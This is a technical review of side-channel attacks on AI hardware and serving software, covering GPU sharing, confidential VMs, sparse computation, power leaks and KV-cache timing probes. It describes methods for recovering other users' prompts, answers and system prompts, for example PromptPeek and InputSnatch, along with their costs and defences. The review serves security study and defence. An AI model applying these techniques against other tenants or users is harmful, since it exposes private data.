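The media engines compress and decompress video and JPEG images. The monitoring library also reports how busy each engine is, and Miao and colleagues used these readings to build covert channels of 0.5 to 2 bits per second under MPS. They used the video decoder's load as a side channel to identify which of 40 websites with videos a victim had opened, with 89.17% accuracy from five readings per second. The JPEG engine leaks information about a model in training, because a more complex network spends longer on each image and so requests new images less often.

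Restricting the library would be an easy first defence, but probably not a complete one, because an attacker might still be able to detect another user by timing their own video encoding task. When two such tasks ran together, each took twice as long.

MIG gives each instance its own media and copy engines, but all instances share the PCIe link to the CPU and its memory. In tests on an A100, the time to copy data to one instance grew roughly in proportion to the number of instances copying at once. A covert channel between instances reached 6.8 kilobits per second with a 3.3% bit error rate. Its capacity by the formula above is about 5.4 kilobits per second, more than three times the best result for memory barriers.

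PCIe traffic is more limited as a side channel. An attacker could use it to identify which of 12 language models a victim in another instance was running, with 93.75% accuracy, but the victim kept some of the model's weights in CPU memory and moved them to the GPU as needed. Gu and colleagues point out that a model that fits in GPU memory causes very little PCIe traffic while it runs. Miao and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA in February 2024, and NVIDIA acknowledged receipt.

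### Address translation on virtual GPUs

NVIDIA GPUs have three levels of TLB, and all the cores share the last one. Gu and colleagues report that in 2023 other researchers found that MIG did not divide the TLB on Ampere, the A100's generation. An attacker could use the shared TLB to identify image-recognition models, but only while they were loading. According to NVIDIA, Hopper GPUs have a mitigation.

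VMs on a virtual GPU also share the last-level TLB, which Jin and colleagues used for a Prime+Probe attack from one VM on another. The VMs take turns computing, so they can't contend for the cores, and the attack had to rely on state that remains after a VM's turn ends. Jin and colleagues chose the TLB over the data caches because a turn lasts milliseconds, long enough for a program to overwrite much of a data cache. The TLB fills more slowly because each entry covers far more memory than a cache line.

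A memory limit nearly prevented the attack. On the A10, a common GPU for this service, the last-level TLB has 256 sets of eight entries. With the page size that CUDA uses on virtual GPUs, each entry covers 32 megabytes, so an attacker who wants to fill any chosen set needs

32 MB × 8 × 256 = 64 GB

of memory. A VM usually gets between 4 and 12 gigabytes. However, the researchers found that memory from a graphics interface comes in much smaller pages, with which an entry covers only 1 megabyte. The requirement drops to 2 gigabytes, which fits. The limit had looked like protection, but nobody had designed it as such.

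The attack identified which web pages the user of another virtual desktop was visiting, with up to 91% accuracy. It also revealed hidden opponents in the video game *Counter-Strike 2*. NVIDIA embargoed the finding, then lifted the embargo in March 2025 after deciding the issue was not a bug. The company added that newer architectures would isolate TLBs better. Customers therefore cannot assume that a vendor will treat every leak between VMs as a defect.

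### Links between GPUs, and between CPU and GPU

Giving each customer a whole GPU removes the shared caches and TLBs, but servers often connect their GPUs through NVLink, NVIDIA's fast interconnect. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) found two kinds of leak in this link. Two programs on different GPUs can slow down each other's transfers, which gave a covert channel of 70.59 kilobits per second with 4.78% of bits wrong. NVIDIA's performance counters also reveal other programs' traffic, because some of them count all the data that crosses the link, not just the program's own.

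The second leak worked even between VMs on Google Cloud that had separate GPUs. NVLink connected the GPUs, but the VMs didn't use it, so they couldn't slow each other down. The counters in the attacker's VM still changed with the victim's activity, and Zhang and colleagues used them to identify, with an F1 score above 88%, which 3D character the victim was rendering.

NVIDIA had already released a driver update that can restrict access to the counters. But cloud customers can choose the driver in their own VM, so an attacker can install an older version, and the victim's updated driver doesn't help. A restriction like this has to be enforced somewhere the attacker doesn't control. The study covered only P100 and V100 GPUs, which are several generations old, and left newer versions of NVLink for future work, so it is weak evidence about a current rack of 72 GPUs.

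On Apple's M1, the CPU and GPU are on the same chip and share a system-level cache. *SLAC* (Xu, Roy and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary CPU program can use this cache to observe the GPU. Data that the GPU reads goes directly into the shared cache, but data that the CPU reads gets there only after the CPU's L2 cache evicts it. The attacker's program therefore overfills the L2 cache until its older data spills into the shared cache. It then waits for the GPU to work and checks which of its data is no longer in the shared cache.

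A covert channel of this kind reached 62.5 kilobits per second, or 400 if the attacker also used the GPU to fill the cache. Earlier attacks on the M1 could measure only how much of the shared cache was in use. Xu and colleagues could monitor individual cache sets, which gave them enough detail to recover text. With two small language models, TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, they recovered keywords from prompts with up to 94.8% accuracy and words from the answers with up to 88.9%. The attack comes from a malicious program on the user's own computer, not from another cloud customer.

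### The inventory and its gaps

The table lists these channels by component. The tests differed in the number of candidates and the amount of background activity, so the percentages can't be used to rank the channels.

| Component | How users share it | Isolation claimed | Published channel | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute time | In turns | One program runs at a time | Length of turns (Kim and colleagues) | F1 of 94.40% for 20 models |
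| L2 cache under MIG | Separate slices | Cache attacks mitigated, according to NVIDIA | Memory barriers (Gu and colleagues) | 1.57 kbit/s; F1 of 94.28% for 20 models |
| Memory clock | One clock for all | None | Frequency (Miao and colleagues) | 0.5 bit/s |
| Media engines under MPS | At the same time | None | Load on the engine (Miao and colleagues) | Up to 2 bit/s; 89.17% for 40 websites |
| PCIe link under MIG | At the same time | None for the link | Transfer delays and traffic counts (Miao and colleagues) | 6.8 kbit/s; 93.75% for 12 models |
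| Last-level TLB under vGPU | In turns, not cleared | Separate memory for each VM | Prime+Probe (Jin and colleagues) | Up to 91% for web pages |
| NVLink | At the same time | Separate VMs and GPUs | Contention and traffic counters (Zhang and colleagues) | 70.59 kbit/s; F1 above 88% between VMs |
| System-level cache on Apple's M1 | CPU and GPU at the same time | None | Prime+Probe (Xu and colleagues) | 400 kbit/s; up to 94.8% for prompt keywords |

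Such a table can include only components that someone outside NVIDIA knows about and has thought to test. NVIDIA has built video encoders into its GPUs since the Kepler generation of 2012, but Miao and colleagues believe their study was the first to look for leaks there. Other researchers had to work out the structure of the TLBs by experiment. Gu and colleagues used an NVIDIA software tool to discover two additional kinds of memory barrier, and they could find no official description of the read instruction their attack relies on.

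Miao and colleagues' table of leaks outside the compute cores is partly guesswork. Its entries for the memory controller and the crossbar come from attacks on CPUs that they expect to carry over to GPUs. These entries are reasonable things to test, but they are not evidence of a leak. A component's absence from the table doesn't suggest that it is safe, either. A formal search for leftover state doesn't depend on such a list, but it requires the chip's RTL.

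Even a complete list of components would not be enough to find every leak. Someone checking MIG component by component would have approved the L2 cache, because each instance has its own slices and normal activity in one never evicts data from another. The leak comes from an operation that acts on all the slices together. In the attack on time slicing, the schedule itself carries the information, so the attack doesn't depend on any particular component.

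A better inventory would cross components with operations, as Kemmerer's matrix does for the attributes of shared resources. Gu and colleagues in effect filled in part of one row, the L2 cache, by testing reads, writes, kernel launches, memory management, and creating and destroying contexts. They looked first for evictions and then for additional requests. Ten components and ten operations would make 100 combinations, each of which might show up in several kinds of measurement. Indirect effects add more, as when a kernel launch causes the driver to issue a barrier.

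Partitions on one GPU also have to share some hardware. MIG instances, for example, all reach the CPU through the GPU's single PCIe link. An operator can divide that link's bandwidth into fixed shares, but then other customers can't use a share that one customer leaves idle.

The inventory also has to be redone for each new generation of chips. NVIDIA says it mitigated the A100's TLB leak under MIG in the H100, but kernel launches on the H100 began to issue barriers that other instances can detect.

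## Leaks from a model's own memory accesses and power use

Most of the GPU leaks above reveal how busy a victim is or which model it runs. To recover text, an observer needs some part of the computation to depend on which tokens are processed. Little of a dense language model's computation does, because the model reads the same weights in the same order for every input.

Leaks appear where the software departs from this regularity. Some steps use a token's number as an address in a table, like the key-dependent lookups in AES. Others save time by skipping work that would hardly affect the result, and what they skip depends on the token. Power use can vary even when the addresses don't, because it depends on the values the chip processes and which parts are switched on.

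Three questions help to sort these leaks: which step depends on the secret, what the secret is, and what access an observer needs.

| Step that depends on the secret | Secret | Access the observer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up each token's vector | Prompt and answer | An ordinary program on the same computer |
| Turning the answer's tokens into text | Answer | An ordinary program on the same CPU core |
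| Splitting the prompt into tokens | Prompt | Control of the host machine, and permission to send prompts |
| Skipping inactive neurons | Prompt and answer | Control of the host machine, and a copy of the model |
| Skipping less relevant earlier tokens | Attributes of the prompt, words of the answer | An ordinary program on the same GPU |
| Skipping layers or experts | Path through the model, presence of an example in the training data | A program on the same CPU core, or response times |
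| Skipping zeros in an image network | Weights | A view of the accelerator's memory traffic |
| Multiplying matrices of particular sizes | Architecture | A program on the same CPU |
| Computing with particular values | Architecture, weights and input | Usually physical access |

### Looking tokens up in a table

Each token has a number *t*, and row *t* of the embedding table W holds the values the model uses to represent that token's meaning. Mathematically, the model multiplies the table by a vector with a 1 in position *t* and zeros everywhere else. The full multiplication would read every row and reveal nothing about *t*, but every row except W[*t*] contributes zero, so the software reads only that row.

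*I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed that another program can observe this read. The victim runs a language model on a personal computer, where popular software keeps the embedding step on the CPU even if a GPU does the rest. The attacker's program needs no special privileges. It opens the same model file as the victim, so the two share the embedding table in physical memory, and the attacker can use Flush+Reload to see which rows the model has just read. The model feeds every token it generates back into itself, so the reads reveal the answer as well as the prompt.

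The cache reveals the tokens but not always their order. During decode, the reads come one at a time at regular intervals, which also helps to separate them from noise. During prefill, the CPU processes the prompt's tokens in parallel, so their reads arrive in a jumbled order. Gao and colleagues trained one language model to clean up the recovered answer and a second to put the prompt's tokens in order, using the answer as context. On llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, the recovered answers were on average 94.8% similar to the originals and the recovered prompts 82.7%. Similarity is one minus the edit distance, which is roughly the share of the text that someone would have to change to match the original.

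An attacker who can't share the table's memory can instead watch the last step, when the software converts each token number in the answer back into text, usually by looking it up in a table on the CPU. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, observed these lookups with Prime+Probe, which needs no shared data. One lookup barely disturbs the cache, so the attacker has to measure at the right moment. The attacker can detect when a lookup begins by using Flush+Reload on the library's shared conversion code.

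Many tokens still produce similar cache patterns, since an L1 cache typically has 64 sets and a vocabulary can have more than 100,000 tokens. Weiss and colleagues grouped tokens with similar patterns, gave each group a symbol, and trained a language model to translate sequences of symbols into text. They recovered the meaning of answers from local models on a laptop and a desktop, and from OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people run on their own machines.

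They call their target universal because every model's output has to become text. But the attack works only if the attacker shares a physical core with the victim through hyper-threading and has first sent its own prompts to learn which patterns belong to which tokens. Some libraries also arrange the table differently each time they start, so the attacker has to relearn the patterns after a restart.

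### What an encrypted virtual machine still shows its host

A customer who doesn't trust the cloud provider can rent a confidential virtual machine (VM). The CPU encrypts the VM's memory and stops the host, the provider's software that runs the VMs, from reading it. The host still decides when the VM runs and which physical memory it gets, and it still shares caches with the VM. *TDXRay*, by Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, examines how much the host can learn from this under Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's technology for confidential VMs.

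The host can see which memory pages the VM uses. TDX lets the host temporarily block a page because moving a VM to another machine requires it. If the VM touches a blocked page, the VM stops and the host learns which page it was. The host keeps all but one of the pages it wants to track blocked, which gives it an ordered list of accesses to those pages.

Cache measurements narrow the location of each access from 4 kilobytes to 64 bytes. The host gets only zeros when it reads the VM's private memory, but how long the read takes depends on whether the VM's data was in the cache. Hornetz and colleagues found two other methods that don't need a precise clock. One checks whether a hardware transaction (a group of operations that succeeds or fails as a whole) completes, and the other uses an instruction that waits for activity at a memory address.

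They then used these signals to attack the llama.cpp tokenizer, which splits a prompt into tokens and stores its vocabulary in a hash map. A formula assigns each string to one of many short lists, and the program checks that list entry by entry until it finds the string. The host can see which entries the program checked and where it stopped.

The host first finds the entries in memory by sending prompts with known tokens and watching which pages the VM uses. For the 128,256 tokens of Llama 3.2, this took about six hours, and the result stayed valid until the program restarted. The host then needed only one observation of each prompt. It recovered 287 of 500 one-sentence questions perfectly with Llama 3.2 and 316 with Gemma 3, with average similarities of 91.5% and 94.2%. In a second test with 500 invented personal profiles, it obtained complete credit card details in 79.2% and 93.6% of cases.

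The victim in these tests had a single virtual core and ran everything on the CPU. Moving the model to a GPU wouldn't stop the attack, because tokenization normally stays on the CPU. A secret vocabulary would stop the current attack, but most private models are built from public ones and keep the same vocabulary.

None of this violates the vendors' security claims. According to Hornetz and colleagues, Intel's threat model for TDX excludes microarchitectural side channels and leaves developers to assess and contain them. AMD's counterpart, SEV-SNP, explicitly excludes attacks in which the host monitors page accesses and the rate of page faults. Intel has nevertheless made some attacks harder, for example by denying the host direct access to the VM's page tables. The vendors therefore promise to keep the contents of memory confidential, but not the pattern in which a program uses it.

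Developers can change that pattern by replacing the hash map with a data-oblivious one, in which all lookups produce indistinguishable memory accesses. When Hornetz and colleagues did this, lookups became 53 to 369 times slower, depending on the maximum length of the stored strings, but still took only microseconds per token, which is little compared with running the model on a short prompt. The number of lookups remains visible unless the software also pads it, and the change protects only this table.

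### Why skipping work creates a signal

Protecting the tables isn't enough if the model's arithmetic also depends on the text. Much of that arithmetic takes place in feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer first computes an activation *a* for each of its thousands of neurons. It then adds up the neurons' output weights *w*, each multiplied by its activation:

y = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ.

In some models, most neurons' activations are exactly zero. A serving engine can save time by not reading those neurons' weights, since they don't affect the result. But which weights it reads then depends on the token.

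*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) exploits this against PowerInfer, an engine that skips inactive neurons, running in a TDX virtual machine. The attacker controls the host and has a copy of the model's weights, but can't send prompts. The attacker learns where the weights are in memory by watching the VM load the model from disk. In four of the five models tested, a neuron's output weights are 4,096 two-byte numbers, which take up 8 kilobytes, or two pages. Page accesses alone therefore show whether a neuron was active.

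Fifteen yes-or-no readings could at best distinguish 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tokens, just enough for the smallest vocabulary in the study. Real neurons don't distinguish tokens that efficiently, so Jo and colleagues used up to 100 neurons from the first layer, chosen because their combined readings carried the most information. To recover each token, the attacker uses the copy of the model to rank possible next tokens by probability, then guesses the first one that would activate the same neurons.

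With 100 neurons, the recovered prompts and answers had a BLEU score above 0.95 for every model and dataset. BLEU measures how many short sequences of tokens two texts share, and 1 is a perfect match. Monitoring slowed the victim by 3.7% to 7.2%. However, a text can have a high BLEU score and still contain important mistakes. With 40 neurons or fewer, the attack turned "19 April 1984" into "19 April 2001" and "November" into "September". Such errors can't be corrected from context, and the affected details may be what the user most wants to keep private.

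The signal also depends on where the neurons run. Some engines run the most active neurons on a GPU and the rest on the CPU. When the attacker could see only the less active half, three models still leaked everything, but the score for OPT-6.7b fell to 0.03 even with 400 neurons. Two of the five models naturally have few zero activations, so the researchers had to set the smallest half to zero. This is therefore a weakness of sparse CPU serving, not of ordinary dense engines.

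Sparse attention saves work by reading the keys and values of only the earlier tokens that seem most relevant, for example the top 10%. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *SPARLEAK* that this selection reveals what a user is asking about. Queries that differed only in the illness mentioned, such as asthma or obesity, made the model read different parts of the same instructions.

In this case, the attacker runs an ordinary program on the same unpartitioned GPU as the victim, an NVIDIA L20 in the tests. The victim's service puts the same public instructions before every question, and the keys and values for those instructions stay in the same memory pages. During prefill, the attacker uses the data that the model's reads displace in the L2 cache to estimate how often the model reads each page. During decode, the attacker uses the TLB to detect which pages the model reads for each new token.

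A page holds several tokens' keys and values, so Chen and colleagues estimated the pattern within each page from the usual shape of sparse attention. A trained classifier then identified attributes of the question, such as one of 60 illnesses or the user's gender, with an average accuracy of 90.9%. For illnesses on one version of Llama 3, the estimates raised accuracy from 66.5% to 88.4%. The estimates can't have added information about the attributes that the page readings lacked, so they presumably made the patterns easier for the classifier to learn.

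Chen and colleagues also report 87.3% accuracy for the answers' tokens, but the classifier only had to choose each token from a limited set that the researchers had compiled for the task. A busy provider would also be a harder target because, with continuous batching, several requests may read the shared instructions in the same step, which would mix their patterns.

Hiding the selection worsens the model's answers or slows it down. When Chen and colleagues replaced 30% of the selected tokens with random ones, the attack's average accuracy on Llama 3 fell from 90% to 73%. The quality of the model's answers fell much further, from 0.48 to 0.16 on ROUGE, a measure of overlap with reference texts. Reading dummy pages would preserve the answers but lose some of the time that sparse attention saves.

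The problem predates language models. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes an early attack on accelerators for convolutional networks, which mostly process images. The accelerators encrypted their data but didn't hide which memory addresses they used. They also saved work by not storing zeros, so an attacker could vary the input, watch when an output changed from zero to nonzero, and infer the weights from this.

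Another early attack, Cache Telepathy, worked without any skipping. It monitored which matrix functions a CPU called and how often, which revealed the sizes of the matrices. This reduced the number of possible architectures for the image network VGG-16 from 5.4 trillion to 16.

### Leaks through power

Chips save energy by switching off unused parts, a technique called power gating. Switching a part back on takes time. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) measured this delay in AMX, the matrix multiplication unit in the cores of recent Intel server CPUs. A multiplication takes about 50 clock cycles if the unit has just been used. As the idle time grows, this rises in steps to 600, 6,000, 9,000 and finally 20,000 cycles.

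An attacker on the same core can run a multiplication after the victim's turn. If it is fast, the victim used the multiplication unit recently. This timing difference matters for models that do different amounts of work for different inputs, such as those that stop at a middle layer if they are confident of the result. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so an early stop is evidence that the data included the example.

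The attack detected early stops in a small image classifier with 99.72% accuracy. For a 24-layer language model that could stop after layer 12, it distinguished training examples from others with 81% accuracy. It also identified which of two experts in a mixture-of-experts model had processed an input. Its accuracy was 100% when the experts differed by at least eight layers, 82% at four layers and 46% at two, which is no better than guessing. The experts in Mixtral, a widely used model of this type, are all the same size, so the perfect score is little evidence that the attack would work on such models.

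Fixing the CPU's clock speed didn't remove the delays, and Kalyanapu and colleagues also observed them inside SGX, an older Intel feature that protects part of a program from the operating system. Keeping the unit always on would close the channel but use up to 12% more power. Keeping it in its deepest sleep between operations would slow the work by 35%. The researchers prefer resetting the unit whenever the core switches programs, which would use 2% to 12% more power. This stops one program from detecting another's use of the unit, but the victim's own response times can still vary. The researchers reported the problem to Intel, and in June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update against the most serious variants.

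Physical measurements can reveal more, because a chip's power consumption and electromagnetic emissions also depend on the numbers it processes. A dense model that reads the same addresses for every input can therefore still leak information. In simple power analysis, one of two methods that Mohammadi and colleagues distinguish, the attacker looks at a single recording. Convolutions, for example, produce a repeating pattern that ends when the next type of layer begins, so the recording reveals the architecture.

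Differential power analysis recovers a model's weights. The attacker runs the model on many known inputs and records its power use each time. For every possible value of one weight, the attacker calculates how power use should vary across those inputs. The value whose predictions correlate best with the recordings is probably correct. A 16-bit weight has only 65,536 possible values, so the attacker can try them all and move on to the next weight. But errors accumulate, because a wrong weight in an early layer distorts the predictions for later layers.

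Mohammadi and colleagues describe BarraCUDA, an attack that used electromagnetic emissions in this way to extract weights from a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for embedded devices. The attack required about 15 million recordings, taken over ten days with a probe next to the GPU, and the attacker had to know the architecture. Researchers have also recovered inputs. On one accelerator, they used a classifier to recognise handwritten digits from the emissions with about 88% accuracy, without knowing the model.

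These results make physical attacks a serious concern for cameras, drones and other devices that an attacker can take home. They don't show that anyone could extract the billions of weights in a large language model from a data-centre GPU. Power attacks don't always require physical access, though. Mohammadi and colleagues cite remote ones in clouds that rent out FPGAs, chips whose circuits customers can configure.

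### Two surveys and what their categories miss

Mohammadi and colleagues sort attacks by leakage source, method, access, target hardware and objective. The leakage sources they list are caches, memory, timing, power, electromagnetic emissions and switches between programs on a GPU. *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of attacks on memory in general, sorts attacks into five main categories: timing, access patterns, signals, fault injection and resource contention. It divides timing into speculative execution, caches, paging and general execution time.

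In both surveys, the categories overlap because they mix the causes of leaks with ways of observing them. An attacker usually detects a cache leak through timing, so it could belong under either heading in Mohammadi and colleagues' list. GATEBLEED's cause is related to power, but the leak is visible through timing. *Memory Under Siege* often gives one attack several labels. It also lists under timing an attack that uses contention for a CPU's execution ports, although contention has its own category. Fault injection is a different kind of category because it describes what the attacker does to the machine.

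Mohammadi and colleagues list a model's architecture, parameters and inputs as objectives. These categories suit an image classifier, whose output is often a single label. But a language model's answer can be as private as the prompt, and the list has no category for it.

Overlapping labels are harmless in a guide to the literature, but they make it impossible to count channels or tell when a list is complete. Both surveys also start from published attacks. Mohammadi and colleagues selected about 30 to 40 representative studies, beginning with highly cited ones, so their classification can't reveal unreported leaks.

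Kalyanapu and colleagues came closer to enumeration by searching machine-learning libraries for branches that lead to a matrix multiplication. They found more than a dozen places where a secret might determine whether AMX runs, including the choice of an expert, an AI agent's choice of tool and the reuse of a KV cache. Such a search can find leaks before anyone exploits them. However, this one covered only one hardware unit, and the researchers built working attacks for only some of the places they found.

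## Key-value caches: what a probe reveals and what an attacker can do with it

An attacker who shares a KV cache with another tenant can sometimes read that tenant's prompt without running a program on the same machine. The attacker sends an ordinary prompt and measures how soon the answer starts. A quick start means that somebody has recently sent a text with the same beginning. How useful this is depends on how the cache matches texts and how much of the text the attacker already knows.

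### How the engine finds stored text

vLLM gives each block of 16 tokens a cache key, which is unrelated to the attention keys inside the block. It computes the cache key with a hash function H, which turns an input of any length into a short code that in practice no other input shares. For blocks of B tokens, *Governing the KV Cache* gives the rule as

h₀ = H(first B tokens), hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, next B tokens).

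Each cache key therefore depends on all the text up to the end of its block. Two prompts have the same third key only if their first 48 tokens are identical. The engine looks up a new prompt's keys in order and stops at the first one it can't find. A prompt of 2,119 tokens fills 132 blocks. The engine can reuse 124 of them for another prompt that first differs at token 1,990, but none if the first difference is at token 5.

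*InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports block sizes of 128 tokens for OpenAI and 64 for DeepSeek. SGLang, another open-source engine, keeps its cache in a radix tree, where prompts share a branch until their tokens differ, so it can reuse a match that ends at any token.

*Governing the KV Cache* reports a TTFT of 149.6 milliseconds for a new 2,119-token prompt and 32.8 milliseconds for a cached one on an A100 running a model with 7 billion parameters. The difference is about 0.9 milliseconds per block. Such measurements are easy to get wrong. If a supposedly new prompt matches something an earlier test left in the cache, both times are short and the channel seems to be absent. The server's counters ruled this out here, since only 0.7% of the lookups for new prompts were hits.

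### What the cache answers and what a guess costs

*Governing the KV Cache* sorts attacks on two axes. The first is the oracle, meaning the answer that a cache gives to a probe:

| Cache | When it finds a match | What a probe reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Block prefix cache, as in vLLM | The text is the same from the start, in whole blocks | How many blocks matched |
| Radix-tree prefix cache, as in SGLang | The text is the same from the start | How many tokens matched |
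| Exact-response cache | The whole prompt is identical | Whether this prompt is stored |
| Semantic cache, as in GPTCache | The meaning is similar enough | Whether anything similar is stored |

The last two store finished answers instead of keys and values. A semantic cache converts each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning. If the vector is close enough to a stored one, the cache returns the old answer without running the model. This saves far more time than a prefix hit, so the difference in response time is easy to see.

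The second axis is the attacker's goal. In this table, V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary and L is the number of unknown tokens.

| Goal | What the attacker knows beforehand | Guesses needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction: recover unknown text | Nothing | V^L |
| Identification: pick the right text from a set | The set of candidates | Size of the set |
| Constrained reconstruction: fill in a form | The template | Number of possible entries |
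| Confirmation: test one text | The text | 1 |
| Enumeration: test every text on a list | The list | Length of the list |

Identification and enumeration need the same requests. They differ in whether the attacker assumes that exactly one candidate is right.

The costs are extremely far apart, even on one cache. Suppose the model has 152,000 tokens in its vocabulary and the attacker knows nothing about a 16-token block. All 16 guesses must be right at once to produce a hit, and there are

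152,000¹⁶ ≈ 10⁸³

possibilities. A language model can rule out most of them, but not enough. If only ten tokens were plausible at each position, 10¹⁶ combinations would remain. At 5,000 requests per minute, the limit that Zheng and colleagues assumed in their tests, trying them all would take almost four million years.

Suppose the prompt comes from a banking application that always uses the template "Show transactions for account [number] in [month]". The attacker can see this template in the application's interface. An unknown eight-digit account number has 10⁸ possible values, and knowing the digits that identify the branch reduces this to between 10⁴ and 10⁶. The attacker needs only one request to find out whether somebody has just asked about a particular account.

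That last figure assumes that the attacker knows everything else up to the end of the block. If the month is in the same block as the account number, confirming the account may take 12 requests, one for each month. The attacker would also need the correct customer name if one appears earlier in the prompt, because each cache key depends on all the text before it. Larger blocks still do little to protect forms, which often contain the most sensitive data.

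The cost V^L for reconstruction is also too high for most caches. It is correct for an exact-response cache, which gives no credit for a partly correct guess. With a prefix cache, the attacker can confirm one block before starting on the next, so the worst case is

(L / B) × V^B.

Guessing unknown tokens is still infeasible when the cache matches blocks of 16 tokens. But if the cache can match single tokens, an attacker needs at most 15.2 million guesses to recover 100 unknown tokens, instead of about 10⁵¹⁸, and a good language model reduces that number to a few thousand.

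### Recovering prompts one token at a time

Two research groups independently built such token-by-token attacks on SGLang in 2024, using different observations. *I Know What You Asked*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, presents PromptPeek, which uses the order in which answers arrive and doesn't measure times. SGLang can order waiting requests by how much of their text is already stored, longest match first.

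Suppose the attacker knows that a stored prompt begins with "Imagine you are". The attacker uses their own language model to generate likely next words and sends a request for each. Before and after these guesses, the attacker sends filler requests that end in an unlikely token, such as a percent sign. Once the first fillers have run, the cache holds their full text. A correct guess also matches in full, so its response arrives among the filler responses. Wrong guesses match one fewer token and come last. The attacker adds the correct word to the known text and repeats the process.

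Wu and colleagues tested PromptPeek on Llama2-13B with one A100. They report average success rates of 95% when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt, 98% when the attacker knew the user's input and wanted the template, and 99% when the attacker knew the template and wanted the input. These rates include partly recovered prompts. Without prior knowledge, PromptPeek fully recovered 899 of 1,000 simple instructions and 120 of 153 role-playing prompts, but only 56 of 180 marketplace prompts, which contained emojis, typos and unusual formatting.

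More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but a few rare ones raised the average to between 126 and 212 per token when the attacker had no prior knowledge. The first part of "Frankish" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with some. These counts exclude filler requests. The attack needs more fillers on each side of the guesses than the server can run at once. The server ran up to 16 requests at once and the attacker sent guesses one at a time, so each guess required more than 32 fillers.

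PromptPeek must also recover the victim's text before the cache evicts it to make room for other requests. The average length of the recovered text began to fall with more than 200 simulated users or less than 70 gigabytes of GPU memory. The attack also requires longest-match scheduling. Wu and colleagues describe this as SGLang's default, but Sun and Xiao more recently found that the ten engines they examined admit requests in order of arrival by default.

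*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measures the time to first token (TTFT) directly and doesn't depend on the schedule. For a model with 70 billion parameters on an A100, Song, Pang and colleagues estimate that processing one token takes about 0.45 milliseconds, while reading its stored keys and values takes about 0.0002 milliseconds. Because the difference is small, they compared each guess with a prompt that was certain to miss and repeated the comparison ten times. This recognised 99% of hits and mistook 0.3% of misses for hits, compared with 88% and 10% for a single comparison.

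The target was the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer puts before every user's message. Each probe stores its own text in the cache, so the attacker must clear the cache before trying again, which also removes the victim's text. The attacker can then send the chatbot any message to make it reload the system prompt, but has no similar way to make another user repeat a private question.

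Song and colleagues tested their attack on 200 system prompts, using a guessing model trained on other prompts from the same collection. They report 89.0% accuracy in recovering tokens, with an average of 5.57 guesses and 111 requests per recovered token. Each guess takes ten comparisons of two requests each, which accounts for all 111 requests, so the figure evidently excludes the requests that clear the cache and reload the system prompt.

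The attacker gave up on a prompt after 80 wrong guesses for one token, so the 89.0% is not the share of each prompt that was recovered. Among the 100 prompts where the attack did best, it recovered 11.58 tokens on average, roughly one short sentence. The longest recovered text had 81 tokens.

To see how block size affects the attack, Song and colleagues simulated a cache that shares text only in units of K tokens:

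| K | Recovery rate | Requests per token, including failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 215 |
| 2 | 81.0% | 287 |
| 3 | 67.5% | 337 |
| 4 | 49.0% | 471 |

The recovery rate falls quickly as K increases, though not nearly as fast as V^K grows, because many short phrases are predictable. A larger unit also saves more time when it hits, so each guess needs fewer measurements. The simulation stops at four tokens, so it can't show exactly what happens at 16. *Governing the KV Cache* notes that vLLM 0.26.0 no longer allows blocks of one token, which rules out this kind of attack on free text in that version.

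### Forms, documents and similar questions

InputSnatch shows that attacks remain possible with 16-token blocks. Zheng and colleagues attacked a simulated medical service running on vLLM. The service inserts a patient's age, gender, disease history, symptoms, duration of illness and type of question into a fixed template. The attacker knows the template and guesses one field at a time. After matching the age and gender, for example, the attacker tries diseases common among such patients.

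The TTFT shows how far the match extends. Zheng and colleagues model it as proportional to n × (n − k) for a prompt of n tokens, of which k are cached. Their classifier determined the exact number of matching blocks in about 87% of cases and the number of matching fields in at least 97%. When it got the block count wrong, it usually chose a neighbouring count, which rarely changed the conclusion about a field because each field covers several blocks.

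Finding the right entry was much harder than detecting it. The researchers limited each attack to five minutes, 5,000 requests per minute and the 250,000 tokens that fitted in the cache. They tried four ways of generating guesses:

| Method | Disease | Symptoms | Whole form | Whole form without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from known entries | 45.5% | 9.0% | 8.0% | 22.0% |
| Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier | 54.0% | 13.5% | 12.5% | 26.5% |
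| Word-by-word probabilities | 62.0% | 12.5% | 9.5% | 49.0% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |

The success rates in the paper's introduction, 62% for part of the input and 12.5% for all of it, come from two different methods. The 49% success rate without limits required an average of about 500,000 guesses and nearly 22 hours per form, far longer than most caches keep a text. The simple classifier's result is the most realistic of these, and the attacker still obtained about one complete medical form in eight.

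Confirmation also works on commercial services if the attacker and victim use them through the same account. Song and colleagues built an application that summarises documents with DeepSeek's model and sends all its users' requests through one developer account. The attacker tried to find out which of 200 known documents another user had uploaded. Each document had 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, so a cache hit saved a lot of time, and the attack was 89% accurate with 5% false alarms. It revealed no text that was new to the attacker, but confirming that a document was uploaded can still be harmful. For example, a law firm's rival may discover a planned merger just by learning that the firm is studying a particular company's accounts.

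An attacker probing a semantic cache doesn't need to guess the victim's exact wording. Song and colleagues tested whether probes of GPTCache could detect that somebody had asked about a particular person with a particular illness. One probe found 81.4% of such questions, and five differently worded probes found 95.4%. They report an average false alarm rate of 5.6% for five probes, but this average includes many unrelated questions. When the victim had asked about the same person with a different illness, the attack wrongly reported a match in 15.2% of cases. An attacker who gets a hit for "Alice" and "heart disease" may therefore have found a question about Alice's diabetes.

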